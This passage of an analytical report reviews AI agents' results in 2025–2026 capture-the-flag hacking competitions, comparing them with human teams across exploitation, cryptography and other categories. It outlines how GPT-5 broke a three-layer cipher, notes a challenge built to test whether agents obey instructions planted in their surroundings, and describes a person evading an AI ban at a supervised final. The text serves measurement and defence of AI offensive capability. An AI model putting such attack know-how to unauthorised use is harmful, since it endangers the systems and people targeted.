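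Hack The Box measures human time from when a participant downloads the files or starts the challenge server until they submit the flag. This is closer to the time actually spent working than the first-solve times used in Cybench, which run from the start of the competition. Palisade estimated a horizon of about one hour. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* gives about 78 minutes for the top 1% of human teams, based on Palisade's chart. Palisade's estimate stayed within the same order of magnitude when it changed the share of teams it treated as experts.

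Petrov and Volkov say agents can "reliably" solve challenges of up to an hour, but a 50% success rate is not reliable by most standards. The one-hour estimate may still understate what agents could do, because the best agent stopped after three hours and the other three had an unsuitable harness. Human times are available only for teams that solved a challenge, so the times for the hardest challenges come from unusually strong teams.

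The estimate combines all the categories, so an hour of cryptography counts the same as an hour of exploitation. It can't show whether an agent had a 50% chance of completing a multi-stage exploit that takes a person an hour.

### CAI in an industrial competition

The security company Dragos runs an annual CTF about industrial control systems, the computers that operate equipment such as power grids and factories. The 2025 event lasted 48 hours in October and had 34 challenges and more than 1,000 teams. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), written by CAI's builders, describes how CAI performed. Their employer, Alias Robotics, sells access to the main model CAI used, but the points and times come from the official scoreboard.

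CAI began more slowly than the best human teams, with 2,900 points after two hours compared with the leader's 7,300. It then solved challenges in several categories, reached 10,000 points after 5.42 hours, and was in first place between hours 7 and 8. Its last solve came at hour 20.3. Its builders stopped it at hour 24 with 32 challenges solved, and it had fallen to sixth by the end of the competition.

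Stopping early probably made little difference to CAI's result. It had two challenges left. No team solved one of them, and only the top three human teams solved the other, a 1,000-point binary called Moot Force. CAI had already tried both and failed, even with human help on Moot Force. With another 24 hours, it could realistically have solved at most one more challenge. The teams in fourth and fifth place had the same 32 solves and 18,900 points as CAI before deductions for hints. CAI used every available hint, which may be why it ranked below them.

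Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise that CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams. That average includes a team that took more than 20 hours and still finished second. The fastest human team was only about ten minutes behind CAI. People working with CAI fetched the challenges, submitted the flags, gave it minimal hints, and sometimes used models from other companies alongside their own.

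### Fast starts and plateaus

Other agents also scored quickly at first and then slowed down. Later in 2025, Palisade tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in three competitions by pasting challenges into ChatGPT or using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When an answer was wrong, the researchers showed the model the error message. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the model was in the top three for a third of the ASIS qualifier but finished 25th of 368 teams. It came 49th of 474 at corCTF and 43rd of 518 at snakeCTF.

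GPT-5 solved ten challenges across the three events, an average of just over three per event. That was enough to beat about 90% of the teams, because most teams solve very few challenges in a hard competition. An agent can therefore rank this high while failing most of the challenges it tries.

CAI slowed down similarly at Pointer Overflow, a two-month competition. It joined on day 51 and solved 44 challenges in the first 8.5 hours, but only 14 more in the next 51.5 hours. Some of the slowdown may reflect breaks, because CAI was running for only 24 of those 60 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that it would have reached the maximum score after about 80 hours. This assumes that CAI would have kept up its average pace, although it had already slowed and the remaining challenges were probably harder.

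An agent's score can plateau before the agent reaches the limit of its ability. Agents can attempt many challenges at once, so they collect the easy points early, and human teams also slow down when the easy points run out. At Dragos, CAI solved seven challenges between hours 8 and 24, while the top five human teams averaged about six. CAI had little left to solve by then. Claude's result at Airbnb is stronger evidence of a limit, because half the challenges were still unsolved and dozens of teams overtook it.

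Long competitions also strain an agent's memory. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. When this was nearly full, Claude wrote a summary of its progress to a file and continued from that. Anthropic found that this generally worked well, but it failed badly in one of the defensive contests. A server displayed an animated aquarium made of text characters whenever someone logged in. The animation filled the context window, and Claude's next summary left out what it had been trying to do. An agent building an exploit could lose a leaked address in the same way, although Anthropic does not say whether memory caused the plateau at Airbnb.

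Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that jeopardy competitions are now "a solved game" for well-designed agents, but CAI did not enter PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, the two events in which Claude scored zero. They also acknowledge that CAI did not solve the last 5% of challenges, which they say typically included multi-stage problems with hidden dependencies. They don't identify these challenges, so it is unclear whether any involved binary exploitation.

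### How much binary exploitation the events contained

Few of these accounts list solves by category. The most detailed information about pwn comes from NeuroGrid, a Hack The Box competition in November with separate tracks for AI agents and people.

| Event | Binary exploitation in the event | Exploitation challenges solved by agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI vs Human | None | None available |
| Dragos | No exploitation category | None available |
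| picoCTF | One of several categories | Claude's solves not listed by category |
| Cyber Apocalypse | No breakdown given | CAI's solves not listed by category |
| Airbnb | No breakdown given | Claude's solves not listed by category |
| Pointer Overflow | No breakdown given | CAI's solves not listed by category |
| ASIS, corCTF and snakeCTF | No breakdown given | None among the three solves analysed |
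| PlaidCTF | One of several categories | None |
| DEF CON qualifier | No breakdown given | None |
| NeuroGrid | 4 of 36 challenges | 2 |

CAI solved all three binary analysis challenges in the Dragos competition. That category is closer to reverse engineering than to pwn, and some of the work was very simple. In one 400-point challenge, players received a program with a warning not to run it. CAI searched the file for readable text, found the flag, and submitted it in under seven minutes.

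Moot Force also provides little evidence about exploitation, even though it was a binary. The organisers placed it in the hardware category, and CAI's attempts included brute-force guessing and looking for differences in response time. Nothing in the builders' account suggests that it required a chain of memory-corruption stages.

PlaidCTF included binary exploitation, but Claude also failed the web and reverse-engineering challenges there. Its score of zero therefore shows that the whole event was too hard for it and doesn't show a particular weakness in binary exploitation. The same problem applies to the qualifier for the DEF CON final, where some human teams used language models themselves.

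Reworr and colleagues analyse three challenges that GPT-5 solved, two in cryptography and one about controlling a simulated power supply. The attack on one of the cryptography challenges, Triple Flavor from snakeCTF, had dependent steps. The challenge encrypted a message in three layers, each with a five-character key drawn from 36 possible characters. One layer has 36⁵, or about 60 million, possible keys, but trying every combination of three keys would take 36¹⁵ attempts, or about 2⁷⁸.

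GPT-5 found a way to search for the keys separately. It chose a message that produced two identical blocks, which the first layer encrypted identically. Combining the two outputs cancelled that layer's effect. The model could then store the results for every possible second key and compare them with the results for every possible third key until two matched. Once it had those two keys, it only had to search for the first. The whole attack took about 2²⁸ operations, and GPT-5 solved the challenge in 24 minutes.

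This shows that a 2025 model could plan an attack in which each step depended on the one before. But GPT-5 could work out the whole method from the challenge's design and then needed only one encrypted message. In a typical pwn challenge, the attacker also has to leak addresses from a running program without crashing it. Reworr and colleagues say current systems need human guidance to chain individual exploits into a full operation.

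Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that 120 AI-agent teams and 958 human teams attempted the same 36 challenges in NeuroGrid. The best human team solved all of them, the best AI team solved 32, and three were not solved by any AI team. *Neurogrid CTF*, by 0ca (2025), whose agent came fifth in the AI track, identifies these three as the medium and hard pwn challenges and a hard blockchain challenge.

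0ca's agent solved the very easy and easy pwn challenges, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro for one and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other. diemoeve writes in *Neurogrid CTF* that the program in the easy challenge, Whisper Vault, was statically linked, meaning its library code was part of the program file. An attacker then has no separately loaded library to locate, so often doesn't need an address leak. Solving Whisper Vault is therefore weaker evidence of chaining than solving a challenge with all five stages.

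All the agents failed a medium pwn challenge in NeuroGrid, although agents solved hard challenges in web security, reverse engineering and coding, so difficulty alone does not easily explain the failure. However, the comparison rests on only four pwn challenges, and the organisers' difficulty labels may not mean the same thing in every category. 0ca suggests that poor tools may be part of the cause, because debuggers produce so much output that they fill the context window. Lack of time is a less likely cause, because CAI, which won the AI track with 41 of 45 flags, ran for 43 hours and solved neither of the harder pwn challenges.

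## The open competitions of 2026

In November 2025, no AI team solved the medium or hard pwn challenge in NeuroGrid. Four months later, players reported that agents were solving nearly every pwn challenge at two open competitions, BSidesSF and the DiceCTF qualifier. Most of the evidence for 2026 comes from scoreboards and players' accounts. A scoreboard shows which team submitted a flag, but not whether a person or a model found it. That makes it harder to tell what agents did alone in 2026 than in 2025, when several developers published results for agents they had entered.

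### BSidesSF

The security conference BSides San Francisco ran its CTF over 48 hours in March. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a first-hand account from a security-testing company, describes the challenges as easy to medium. Only the winning team came close to solving every challenge in 2025, but 16 teams did in 2026, and at least 25 teams solved each challenge. The standings on CTFtime's *BSidesSF CTF 2026* (2026) match this, with 16 of 688 teams tied on 6,244 points.

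Include Security's player says the challenges had not become much easier. The player came fifth alone in 2025 and estimates that the same unaided effort would have come 75th in 2026. The team that finished 75th scored 54% of the maximum, and the median team scored 500 points, or 8%. Some low-scoring teams may barely have played, but the 16 full scores are clearly evidence of what well-prepared teams could do with agents, not of what any entrant could do with a chatbot.

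A simple setup could do well. Include Security ran a separate copy of Claude Code on each challenge, using Claude Opus 4.6, a collection of standard security tools and a one-line prompt. The player checked on the agents, occasionally redirected one and tried some challenges by hand. The entry used a $100-a-month subscription and finished 17th with 97% of the maximum score.

The teams above it had worked on speed, which decided the order of tied teams. According to Include Security, the top ten had automated the whole process. Their software checked the competition website for new challenges, started several agents on each one as it appeared, and submitted any flag found in the output. Teams solved most challenges within minutes of release.

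Veria Labs finished first. According to Shapira (2026) in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, the team reported solving all 52 challenges and won on a tiebreak. Its system, which the team has published, ran several models on the same challenge at once, each in its own container with security tools. Another language model monitored the attempts, passed useful findings between agents and prompted agents that seemed stuck. According to Include Security, GPT-5.4-mini finished the easiest challenges quickly, while Opus 4.6 was slow but reasoned more deeply.

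Running several models at once raises the chance of solving a challenge, as repeated attempts do in pass@k, though the gain is smaller when the models tend to fail on the same challenges. A full score from such a system therefore doesn't show that any one agent was reliable.

Sharing findings could help most with multi-stage exploits. One agent might find an address leak while another works out how to gain control of the program, and the coordinator could combine the two into a complete exploit. Neither account gives an example of this, so it is unclear whether the coordinator did more than save time.

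Include Security says that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could solve everything except a few open-source intelligence (OSINT) challenges, in which players search public sources for information. They solved difficult pwn challenges that would "almost certainly have gone unsolved last year". This is a clear change from the 2025 results, but Include Security does not name those challenges or describe their stages. Some may have been difficult because of an obscure flaw rather than a long exploit.

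The OSINT exception also raises a question about the claim of full automation. All top ten teams solved the OSINT challenges, so either their agents were better at these than Include Security's, or people did part of the work.

Claw-Stack's *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* (2026) reports that a group of agents ran unattended for 24 hours at a smaller event, BearcatCTF 2026, where they solved 40 of 44 challenges and came 20th out of 362 teams. Only the agents' developers vouch for this result.

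### The DiceCTF qualifier

The DiceCTF qualifier, held two weeks before BSidesSF, was a harder competition. It ran online for 24 hours and offered 12 places in the final (CTFtime, 2026). *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, by four researchers at the University of Warwick, reports that models solved every pwn challenge in the qualifier except a Linux kernel challenge, the hardest in the category. The paper describes DiceCTF's pwn challenges as among the hardest in any competition.

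The researchers' evidence is mainly observational. They reviewed published benchmarks, watched live events and community forums, drew on their own experience as players, and interviewed three people. The account of the pwn set comes from one of the researchers, who learned the field through pwn and reverse engineering, and none of the interviewees provides a second account. One interviewee specialises in cryptography, one is an experienced general competitor, and one designs challenges and advises organisers on AI rules. The researchers call the interviews illustrative and their picture of what models can do a snapshot.

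The Warwick researchers do not name the pwn challenges, give solve counts, or explain how they knew that models had solved them. They had more direct evidence for cryptography, where teams that were first to solve several medium challenges openly credited their agents. The researchers mention no such statements about pwn. DiceCTF had no AI policy, and they believe that a team effectively needed AI to compete seriously. "Solved by models" could therefore mean that an agent worked alone, or that an expert chose the approach and had a model write the code.

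The player u1f383 (2026) spent 12 hours, half the length of DiceCTF, solving a Linux kernel challenge called cornelslop. This may be the challenge that models could not solve, but the write-up does not discuss AI, and DiceCTF may have had more than one kernel challenge.

The flaw in cornelslop was a race condition, which appears only when two operations overlap at the right moment. Such a flaw would be hard for an agent to exploit, because agents improve an exploit by running it and reading the result, and a correct exploit for a race condition can fail because of unlucky timing. The agent may then abandon an approach that works. The Warwick researchers also list race conditions among the web security problems that agents still struggle to solve, because the difficulty lies in how the system behaves while running, not in a pattern that a model can recognise from the code.

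The researchers attribute the collapse of pwn mainly to the amount of published material. Standard stack and heap challenges are the most common, so they have the most write-ups for models to learn from. The researchers also found models unexpectedly good at browser exploitation, which is very hard for people but has attracted much public security research.

This explanation does not account for the kernel challenge, because Linux kernel exploitation also has a large public literature and should have become easier for models. The number of write-ups probably matters. The timing and reliability of an exploit may matter separately, but one surviving challenge is too little evidence to tell.

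The researchers also argue that the usual ways of making pwn challenges harder no longer work well. Removing the source code and disguising the program makes a challenge less fun for people but hardly affects agents. Building a challenge around a large application can even help an agent, because it reads code much faster than a person does.

Challenge author Debono (2026) similarly writes in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that models from GPT-5.5 onwards can solve medium-hard challenges in a single attempt, leaving only very hard ones out of reach. Debono works for the security company OtterSec, which sponsored DiceCTF and was launching a $100,000 fund for new competition formats, so the article was partly a case for that fund. It does not discuss the DiceCTF pwn set specifically, but it shows that at least one experienced author had stopped expecting medium-hard challenges to separate people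 from models.

Debono also argues that jeopardy scoreboards increasingly measure how much computing a team can afford. The Warwick researchers heard that one team had spent about $8,000 on models at a European competition in October 2025. At BSidesSF, however, Include Security came close to a full score with a $100 subscription. In an easy-to-medium event, a larger budget seems to have increased speed more than the number of solves. It may lead to more solves in a harder event, where an agent needs many long attempts.

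Include Security and the Warwick researchers both date the change to the months around the turn of the year. The players the Warwick researchers followed noticed a jump in January and February 2026, which the researchers attribute more to larger context windows than to any single new model. By then, some models could take in about a million tokens, enough for a challenge's source code and a long record of tool output. That would help particularly with pwn, where debugger output had been filling agents' context windows in 2025. But larger windows arrived together with better models and harnesses, and players' reports cannot show how much each contributed.

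### DEF CON's qualifier and final

In April, Include Security wrote that agents could not solve most challenges at the hardest competitions, such as hxp's and DEF CON's, without help. The evidence was already somewhat old and came from two events that did not involve the models players used at BSidesSF. Agents could apparently solve hxp's cryptography challenges on their own in December 2025. At the DEF CON final in August 2025, models were a major help in solving two challenges but not much use on the others.

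Because of dynamic scoring, the few challenges that agents can't solve decide the winner. Human skill can therefore still matter at the top of the scoreboard after agents have solved most of the challenges.

The DEF CON qualifier came next, scheduled for 22–24 May under new organisers, the Benevolent Bureau of Birds. According to the Warwick study, the rules allowed teams to use AI but not to have it solve a challenge outright. Teams could declare that they had used no AI, little AI, or AI under human leadership. A Brazilian team of about 73 people declared human-led use and came 28th out of 686 with 20 solves, according to an account by team members, CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026).

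The rules banned agents from solving challenges outright, so the qualifier could not measure what agents could solve alone, and its results can't be compared directly with the zero that Anthropic reported for Claude in 2025. The declarations use labels such as "human-led", which describe a team's general approach, so readers can't tell from them which of the 20 solves depended on a model.

The final in August provides even less evidence about agents. Georgia Tech's article on the final does not mention AI. It reports that Blue Water won with 578,103 points, ahead of 0x4b52 with 454,797 and SuperDiceCodeLovers with 425,686. Official play lasted about 16.5 hours over three days, but teams could also work through the evenings and nights, when agents could have kept running. Blue Water's win is not evidence that AI changed the order of the top teams, because Maple Mallard Magistrates, the winners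 of the previous four years, had become the organisers.

Several of the final's challenges used technology that the organisers had invented, including a computer architecture, a programming language written in bird emoji and a bird-themed version of the web. No earlier write-ups of these systems existed, but an agent can still learn an invented system from its documentation or by experimenting with it. The article does not say which challenges teams found hardest. Under a new scoring rule, a team that lost flags to an attacker could win back some of the points by finding those flags in its recorded network traffic. Total scores therefore reflected traffic analysis as well as exploits, and can't be used to estimate how many exploits a team built.

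AI Village's *HalCTF* announced a separate contest at the same conference, in which teams of up to five would submit an agent in a container. The agent had to attack the targets and submit flags without human help. All agents had to use the organisers' central model service, so a team could not gain an advantage by paying for a better model or more hardware.

This design addresses two problems with the other events of 2026, because every flag comes from an agent and differences in score come mainly from the harness instead of the model. The announcement predates the contest and describes only its format, so it is not evidence of what the agents achieved. It also omits how many targets would involve binary exploitation. Results on those targets would be most useful if the organisers recorded how far each failed attempt got.

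### What the agents left unsolved

The Warwick researchers report that the top team at the Swiss conference Insomni'hack solved 27 of 30 challenges using AI. They treat the other three as a sign of where people still have an advantage. The table lists these three with the failures from the other open events.

| Challenge | Event | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel exploit | DiceCTF qualifier | Technical difficulty |
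| File set of about 8 GB, handed out physically | Insomni'hack | Too large for the agent's tools |
| Video game on a physical console | Insomni'hack | Someone had to play it by hand |
| Socializer | Insomni'hack | Someone had to manipulate the organisers in person |
| A few OSINT challenges | BSidesSF | Not explained |
| Four challenges | BearcatCTF | Not explained |

None of the three Insomni'hack challenges is evidence that agents struggle with exploitation. One required pressing buttons on a console, which an agent cannot physically do even if it understands the game's code. Socializer tested social skill in a room that the agent could not enter. An agent might have solved either of these two if a person had carried out its instructions.

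The 8 GB challenge is a less clear case. Its size was a practical obstacle, but deciding which parts of so much data to examine is also a technical skill. The researchers say that a large codebase favours agents, which can search text quickly, yet they report that these files were too large for the tools to load. Better tools could remove that obstacle without any improvement in the model's reasoning.

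It is also unclear whether people had an advantage on these three challenges. The researchers do not say whether members of the top team or any other team solved them by hand. If nobody did, the challenges were hard or impractical for everyone.

The best description of what agents find technically difficult comes from Include Security's interview with players on Organizers, a semi-retired top team. They said that agents do worst on challenges that depend on guessing and have little related training data, though people tend to dislike these too. Agents also struggle with attacks on symmetric ciphers, which have fewer write-ups, and with the internals of poorly documented software. The hardest case is documentation that contradicts the source code, because an agent that trusts the documentation will plan an exploit around behaviour the program doesn't have.

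That last difficulty matters for multi-stage exploits. An agent that misunderstands how a program manages memory may choose an otherwise sound sequence of stages that cannot work on that program. It then has to notice the mismatch from the program's behaviour and revise the plan. But the players' remarks are general, and Include Security gives no case of an agent failing for this reason.

Some organisers have designed challenges to exploit other weaknesses in agents. The Warwick researchers report that Silly CTF published a challenge with a visible flag and a warning that any team submitting it would face a ban. Agents set to submit every flag they found would ignore the warning. The challenge tested whether an agent followed instructions in its surroundings rather than whether it could attack a program. The organisers acknowledged that the trick would stop working once players knew about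 it.

### The loss of human baselines

The spread of agents also makes it harder to measure how difficult new challenges are for people. At BSidesSF, first-solve times would usually have been an agent's. Even the results of strong human teams no longer provide a clean comparison, since agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026).

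A competition that bans AI can still provide times for human players if it enforces the ban. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* prohibits every use of language models, including automatic code completion. EPFL, the Swiss university that hosts the event, describes an eight-hour contest with about 20 challenges. The players were in one place, so organisers could watch them. Supervision does not always prevent AI use, however. At a final for the UK's national team, one player reached an AI feature through a search page, despite using a locked-down laptop provided by the organisers. The organisers found out by inspecting the network traffic.

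Another drawback of using in-person finals as a baseline is that the players are a small and unusually skilled group. They are often chosen through online qualifiers where the organisers cannot easily detect AI use. Their times reflect what experts can do rather than how long a challenge takes a typical competitor.

Bans on AI in online competitions take more work to enforce and produce less certain results. The organisers of RITSEC's 2026 competition permitted limited use of AI but barred teams from having it solve entire challenges. After the event, they banned about 100 teams based on write-ups, interviews with the top teams, hallucinated flags, and solve times. sylvie (2026), who designed some of the challenges, explains that a few contained mathematics that a good player would need time to understand but a model would recognise at once. The organisers looked more closely at teams with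 very fast solves but disqualified no one on speed alone.

These challenges also show that human solving time is a limited measure of difficulty for AI. Petrov and Volkov assumed that an agent's chance of success falls as human solving time rises when they estimated a one-hour time horizon. A challenge that takes a person an hour and a model a few seconds does not fit that pattern. A pwn challenge could depart from it in the opposite direction if an experienced player could quickly stabilise an exploit that an agent kept abandoning.

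UMassCTF (2026) could give a more direct comparison because it offered a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" division for traditional human play, with identical challenges and infrastructure. Comparing the two divisions' solve rates on each pwn challenge would show where AI made the most difference. But teams chose their own division, so a gap could also reflect which players each one attracted. Undeclared AI use in the traditional division would make the gap look smaller than it was. It can also be hard to attract strong teams to a human-only division. KalmarCTF gave players without AI their own scoreboard but no prizes, and one Warwick interviewee recalled that few people entered a human-only division at another event because it offered no reward.

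## Human teams that work with language models

In most open competitions in 2026, people and models worked on the same team. Players' accounts, competition data and two studies of logged sessions give some idea of how they divided the work. People helped most when they told the model something it could not find out itself, and least when they only passed its commands to a computer. Little of this evidence comes from binary exploitation.

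### The "ico" solve at the DEF CON final

Wil Gibbs, who played for the team Shellphish, reports solving a challenge called ico at the August 2025 DEF CON final almost entirely with a language model. His teammates had already spent about four hours on it. The model may have found something they had missed, or their work may have ruled out wrong approaches and left it with an easier problem. A run that started from only the organisers' files would better show what the model can do unaided.

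Include Security reported that such solves were unusual at that final. Gibbs also has a stake in how capable AI appears to be at security work, because he is building a company around Artiphishell, an AI security tool, according to Arizona State University's *From hackademic to funded founder*.

A team can spend much of its time on a binary challenge working out what the program does. A model that reads code quickly can save the team hours of that work even if the exploit is short, so a solve credited to a model is not necessarily evidence of chaining.

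### Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark

Hack The Box runs the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a yearly competition for companies' security teams. In 2026 it measured AI use by counting accounts designated for agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports 93 such accounts on 54 teams. Seventeen of the top 25 teams (68%) had one, compared with 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th (21%).

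The count is a rough measure of AI use. It misses players who paste a challenge into a chat window and submit the answer from a personal account. It also includes all 93 agent accounts, though only 46 were active. Agent accounts submitted 4.2% of all flags and earned 4.6% of the points. Their flags were therefore worth slightly more than average, so the agents were not just collecting the easiest points.

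The teams that used agents and finished near the top of the table might have done so without AI, because a company with skilled players is also more likely to have engineers who can set up an agent and a budget to run it. Hack The Box acknowledges that the association between agent use and high rank does not prove causation. A fairer test would assign agents to teams at random, or compare the same team's results with and without agents on challenges of similar difficulty.

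Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because the teams and the number and mix of challenges changed each year. Two teams solved every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The median solve came 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024, 978 minutes in 2025 and 827 minutes in 2026. About 80% of that drop came between 2024 and 2025, whereas players at other competitions noticed a jump in agents' ability in early 2026. The rise in full scores fits the timing of that jump better.

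Hack The Box nevertheless calls AI a leading cause of the faster solves, citing its earlier NeuroGrid competition. The company sells training for people and agents, so it benefits from the conclusion that employers need both. Its report on the 2026 event does not break down results by category or difficulty.

Help Net Security's article on the benchmark has a headline about a human team solving more challenges than the best AI team. That result is from NeuroGrid in November 2025. The 2026 event could not provide the same comparison because people and agents competed on the same teams.

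### NeuroGrid by skill and difficulty

NeuroGrid's AI teams also had people overseeing their agents, so its results partly describe AI-assisted teams. Hack The Box reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams. It divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge, then averaged the ratios. A challenge that very few human teams solved can produce a large ratio and raise the average.

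Of the 958 human teams that attempted a challenge, 441 solved at least one, compared with 87 of the 120 AI teams. Among teams with at least one solve, the average AI team solved 27% of the challenges and the average human team 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Leaving out the teams that solved nothing probably gives a better comparison of those that seriously took part.

The advantage also shrank among stronger teams, from 2.84 in the top quarter to 1.69 in the top 5%. Five per cent of 120 teams is only six, so the last figure depends heavily on a few AI teams. The method Hack The Box describes also doesn't adjust for team size, and diemoeve finished in the top four of the human-only competition while playing alone.

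The ratio rose from 2.40 on very easy challenges to 3.89 on medium ones, then fell to 2.97 on hard ones. Hack The Box attributes the fall to the creative chaining of exploits that hard challenges require. Two of the three challenges that no AI team solved were in pwn, but one of those two was rated medium, where AI teams had their largest overall advantage.

The averages do not show this weakness. The 36 challenges covered nine categories and four difficulty levels, so they probably included one from each category at each level. If the unsolved challenges counted as zero, the other eight medium challenges averaged about 4.4, and the seven hard challenges that AI teams solved averaged about 3.8. The AI teams could therefore be far ahead in most categories while solving none of the harder pwn challenges.

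In the top 5%, AI teams also solved challenges about four times as fast as human-only teams. But SecurityBrief UK, a trade news site, reports that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams. Hack The Box blamed limited oversight and unfamiliarity with the tools, which often left these teams stuck in unproductive loops.

### What players did with an assistant

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) examined such loops in recorded conversations. They ran a 24-hour university competition with 95 participants, 41 of whom joined the study. Most of the 41 were undergraduates, and 17 had never played in a CTF. The competition had 17 challenges, all of them new, so there were no write-ups for a model to recall. The challenges covered reverse engineering, cryptography, forensics, web security and a mixed group,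 with no category for binary exploitation.

The participants could use CTFriend, a chat assistant that offered three of Anthropic's Claude models and had access to a collection of reference material on CTFs. Players usually ran the commands it suggested and pasted the output back into the chat. The researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 players.

Before the event, 80% of the participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. Players also rarely questioned the assistant's suggestions. They took a median of 23 seconds to run a suggested command and reply with its output, and they explicitly rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands.

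The challenge designer reviewed six of the conversations and thought the players mostly acted as an interface between the model and the computer. On harder challenges, players with little CTF knowledge often gave the model too little information at the start and then kept refining an approach that could not work. The designer saw the same failure in the logs of agents that ran alone. A person who only relays commands does not prevent this error and slows each step.

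Players with more knowledge gave the model information it could not get on its own. Members of one high-scoring team told it that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, and included their intermediate results in later prompts. In a pwn challenge, it might be equally useful to tell the model that the program crashes at a different address on each run, since this would indicate that the exploit needs an address leak.

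High-scoring teams tended to hand whole challenges to the model early, perhaps to collect the easy points, and later broke the remaining work into smaller tasks. Lower-scoring teams began with specific questions and gave the model more control as the competition went on, so they gave it the least direction on the problems where it was most likely to need guidance.

Tang and colleagues link these differences to experience with AI. Where the outcome was known, experienced users succeeded in 62% of their tasks and inexperienced users in 27%. Some failures came from badly worded requests, such as when one player asked for a target's social security number and the model refused. Inexperienced users received 91% of such refusals, while agents running the same models did not have this problem.

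However, the researchers measured AI experience by asking people how many security challenges they had solved with AI. People who reported many had also practised solving challenges, so the comparison cannot separate skill with AI from skill at CTFs.

The study's finding that AI experience can make up for weak CTF knowledge also involves a numerical inconsistency. The study reports that 64% of players with little CTF knowledge but substantial AI experience achieved intermediate or high scores. However, the participant counts elsewhere in the paper allow for only three such players, and no whole number of players out of three is 64%.

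A claim about "answer shopping", in which players submit the same challenge repeatedly in the hope of a better answer, has a similar problem. The researchers say this succeeded only 13% of the time, but in their appendix they define the figure as the share of cases that ended in failure. The conversations show that weaker players did this, but the figure is not reliable evidence of how well it worked.

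One complete beginner repeatedly asked the assistant to explain unfamiliar ideas and used the answers to set it new tasks. The player solved several challenges and had the second-highest score among participants with no CTF knowledge. This approach did not require expertise at the start, though one case cannot show how often it works.

### Agents with occasional human guidance

Tang and colleagues also ran four agents on the same challenges, each with the three models available in CTFriend. The agents had up to three attempts per challenge and no human help. Many players on the human teams used the same models through the chat assistant, so the scoreboard compares autonomous agents with AI-assisted teams more than with unaided people.

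| Agent and model | Solved, out of 17 | Points | Place on the human scoreboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent, Sonnet 4.5, with human guidance | 14 | 5,700 | 1st |
| Proprietary agent, Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 4,900 | 2nd |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 4,600 | 3rd |
| Proprietary agent, Opus 4.1 | 10 | 4,300 | 5th |
| Cybench agent, Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 900 | Not given |

The proprietary agent, which had also done well at NeuroGrid, came second without guidance, and its use of the model cost about $95. Participants had a lower opinion of AI after the event than before it. They blamed the models' flawed reasoning and invented details, but the agents' results suggest that how people used the models was also a large part of the problem.

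Harness design mattered too. With the same model, the Cybench agent solved only three challenges. The two best agents could install tools and run ordinary terminal commands, while the older CTF agents depended on a fixed set of tools or special commands. One of these older agents failed the web challenges largely because its network tool could not hold an interactive session.

For the result in the first row of the table, the researchers asked the proprietary agent's developers to retry the five challenges it had failed, helping it when needed. They solved two more, and the 800 extra points mean that one was easy and the other medium. Two medium challenges and a hard one remained unsolved even with guidance.

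One of the two extra solves was a reverse-engineering challenge in which a program revealed the flag after the user entered the right password. The program needed a graphical display, which the agent's environment did not have. When working alone, the agent had used up its budget trying to make the program run.

A person with reverse-engineering experience then stepped in three times. The first time, they told the agent to stop trying to run the program and to read its code instead. Next, they supplied a list of common passwords that a firewall had prevented the agent from downloading. Finally, after checking that the agent had understood the decryption, they told it to examine more of the program. The agent then found thousands of calls to a random-number function, which it had to reproduce to recover the flag.

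Only some of this help required judgment. The password list made up for a restriction in the environment, and a harness with a display might have prevented the original loop. The agent did the detailed code analysis itself, but telling it to look at more of the code was closer to planning, because the person had to recognise that its result was correct but incomplete.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because the developers returned only to challenges that the agent had already failed, and the researchers do not report giving it the same extra time without help. Another autonomous attempt might also have solved one of the five. The account of the reverse-engineering challenge is stronger evidence than the change in score, because it describes what stopped the agent and how each intervention let it continue.

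The reverse-engineering results include too few challenges to show that people had an advantage over the strongest agents, each of which solved two of the three. Tang and colleagues conclude that reverse engineering still favours people, because the agents' average solve rate was about 10 percentage points below that of the human teams. The agents averaged about 17% across all 12 combinations, which implies about 27% for the human teams, but the agents' average includes weak models and poorly equipped harnesses. Human guidance still helped with the challenge described above.

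### How much control to give the agent

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared different amounts of human control in a competition where everyone was expected to use AI. The competition was part of New York University's CSAW event and had teams of up to three in North America, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. The challenges covered six categories, including pwn. In each submission, a person directed the model, an agent worked autonomously, or the team combined the two approaches.

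The organisers required full conversation logs or a record of the agent's actions. They checked that the flag followed from the recorded steps and gave no score for a challenge if the submission reached the right answer without explanation. The rules also banned public write-ups and code from outside sources. These checks provide much better evidence of who did the work than an ordinary scoreboard or the general declarations of AI use at the 2026 DEF CON qualifier.

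Xi and colleagues found that autonomous and hybrid submissions had higher completion rates on challenges that required repeated testing and tool use. Binary exploitation usually requires both. The finding is also consistent with the CTFriend conversations, where people spent much of their time copying commands and output. An agent with direct access to the tools avoids that delay, even if its decisions are no better.

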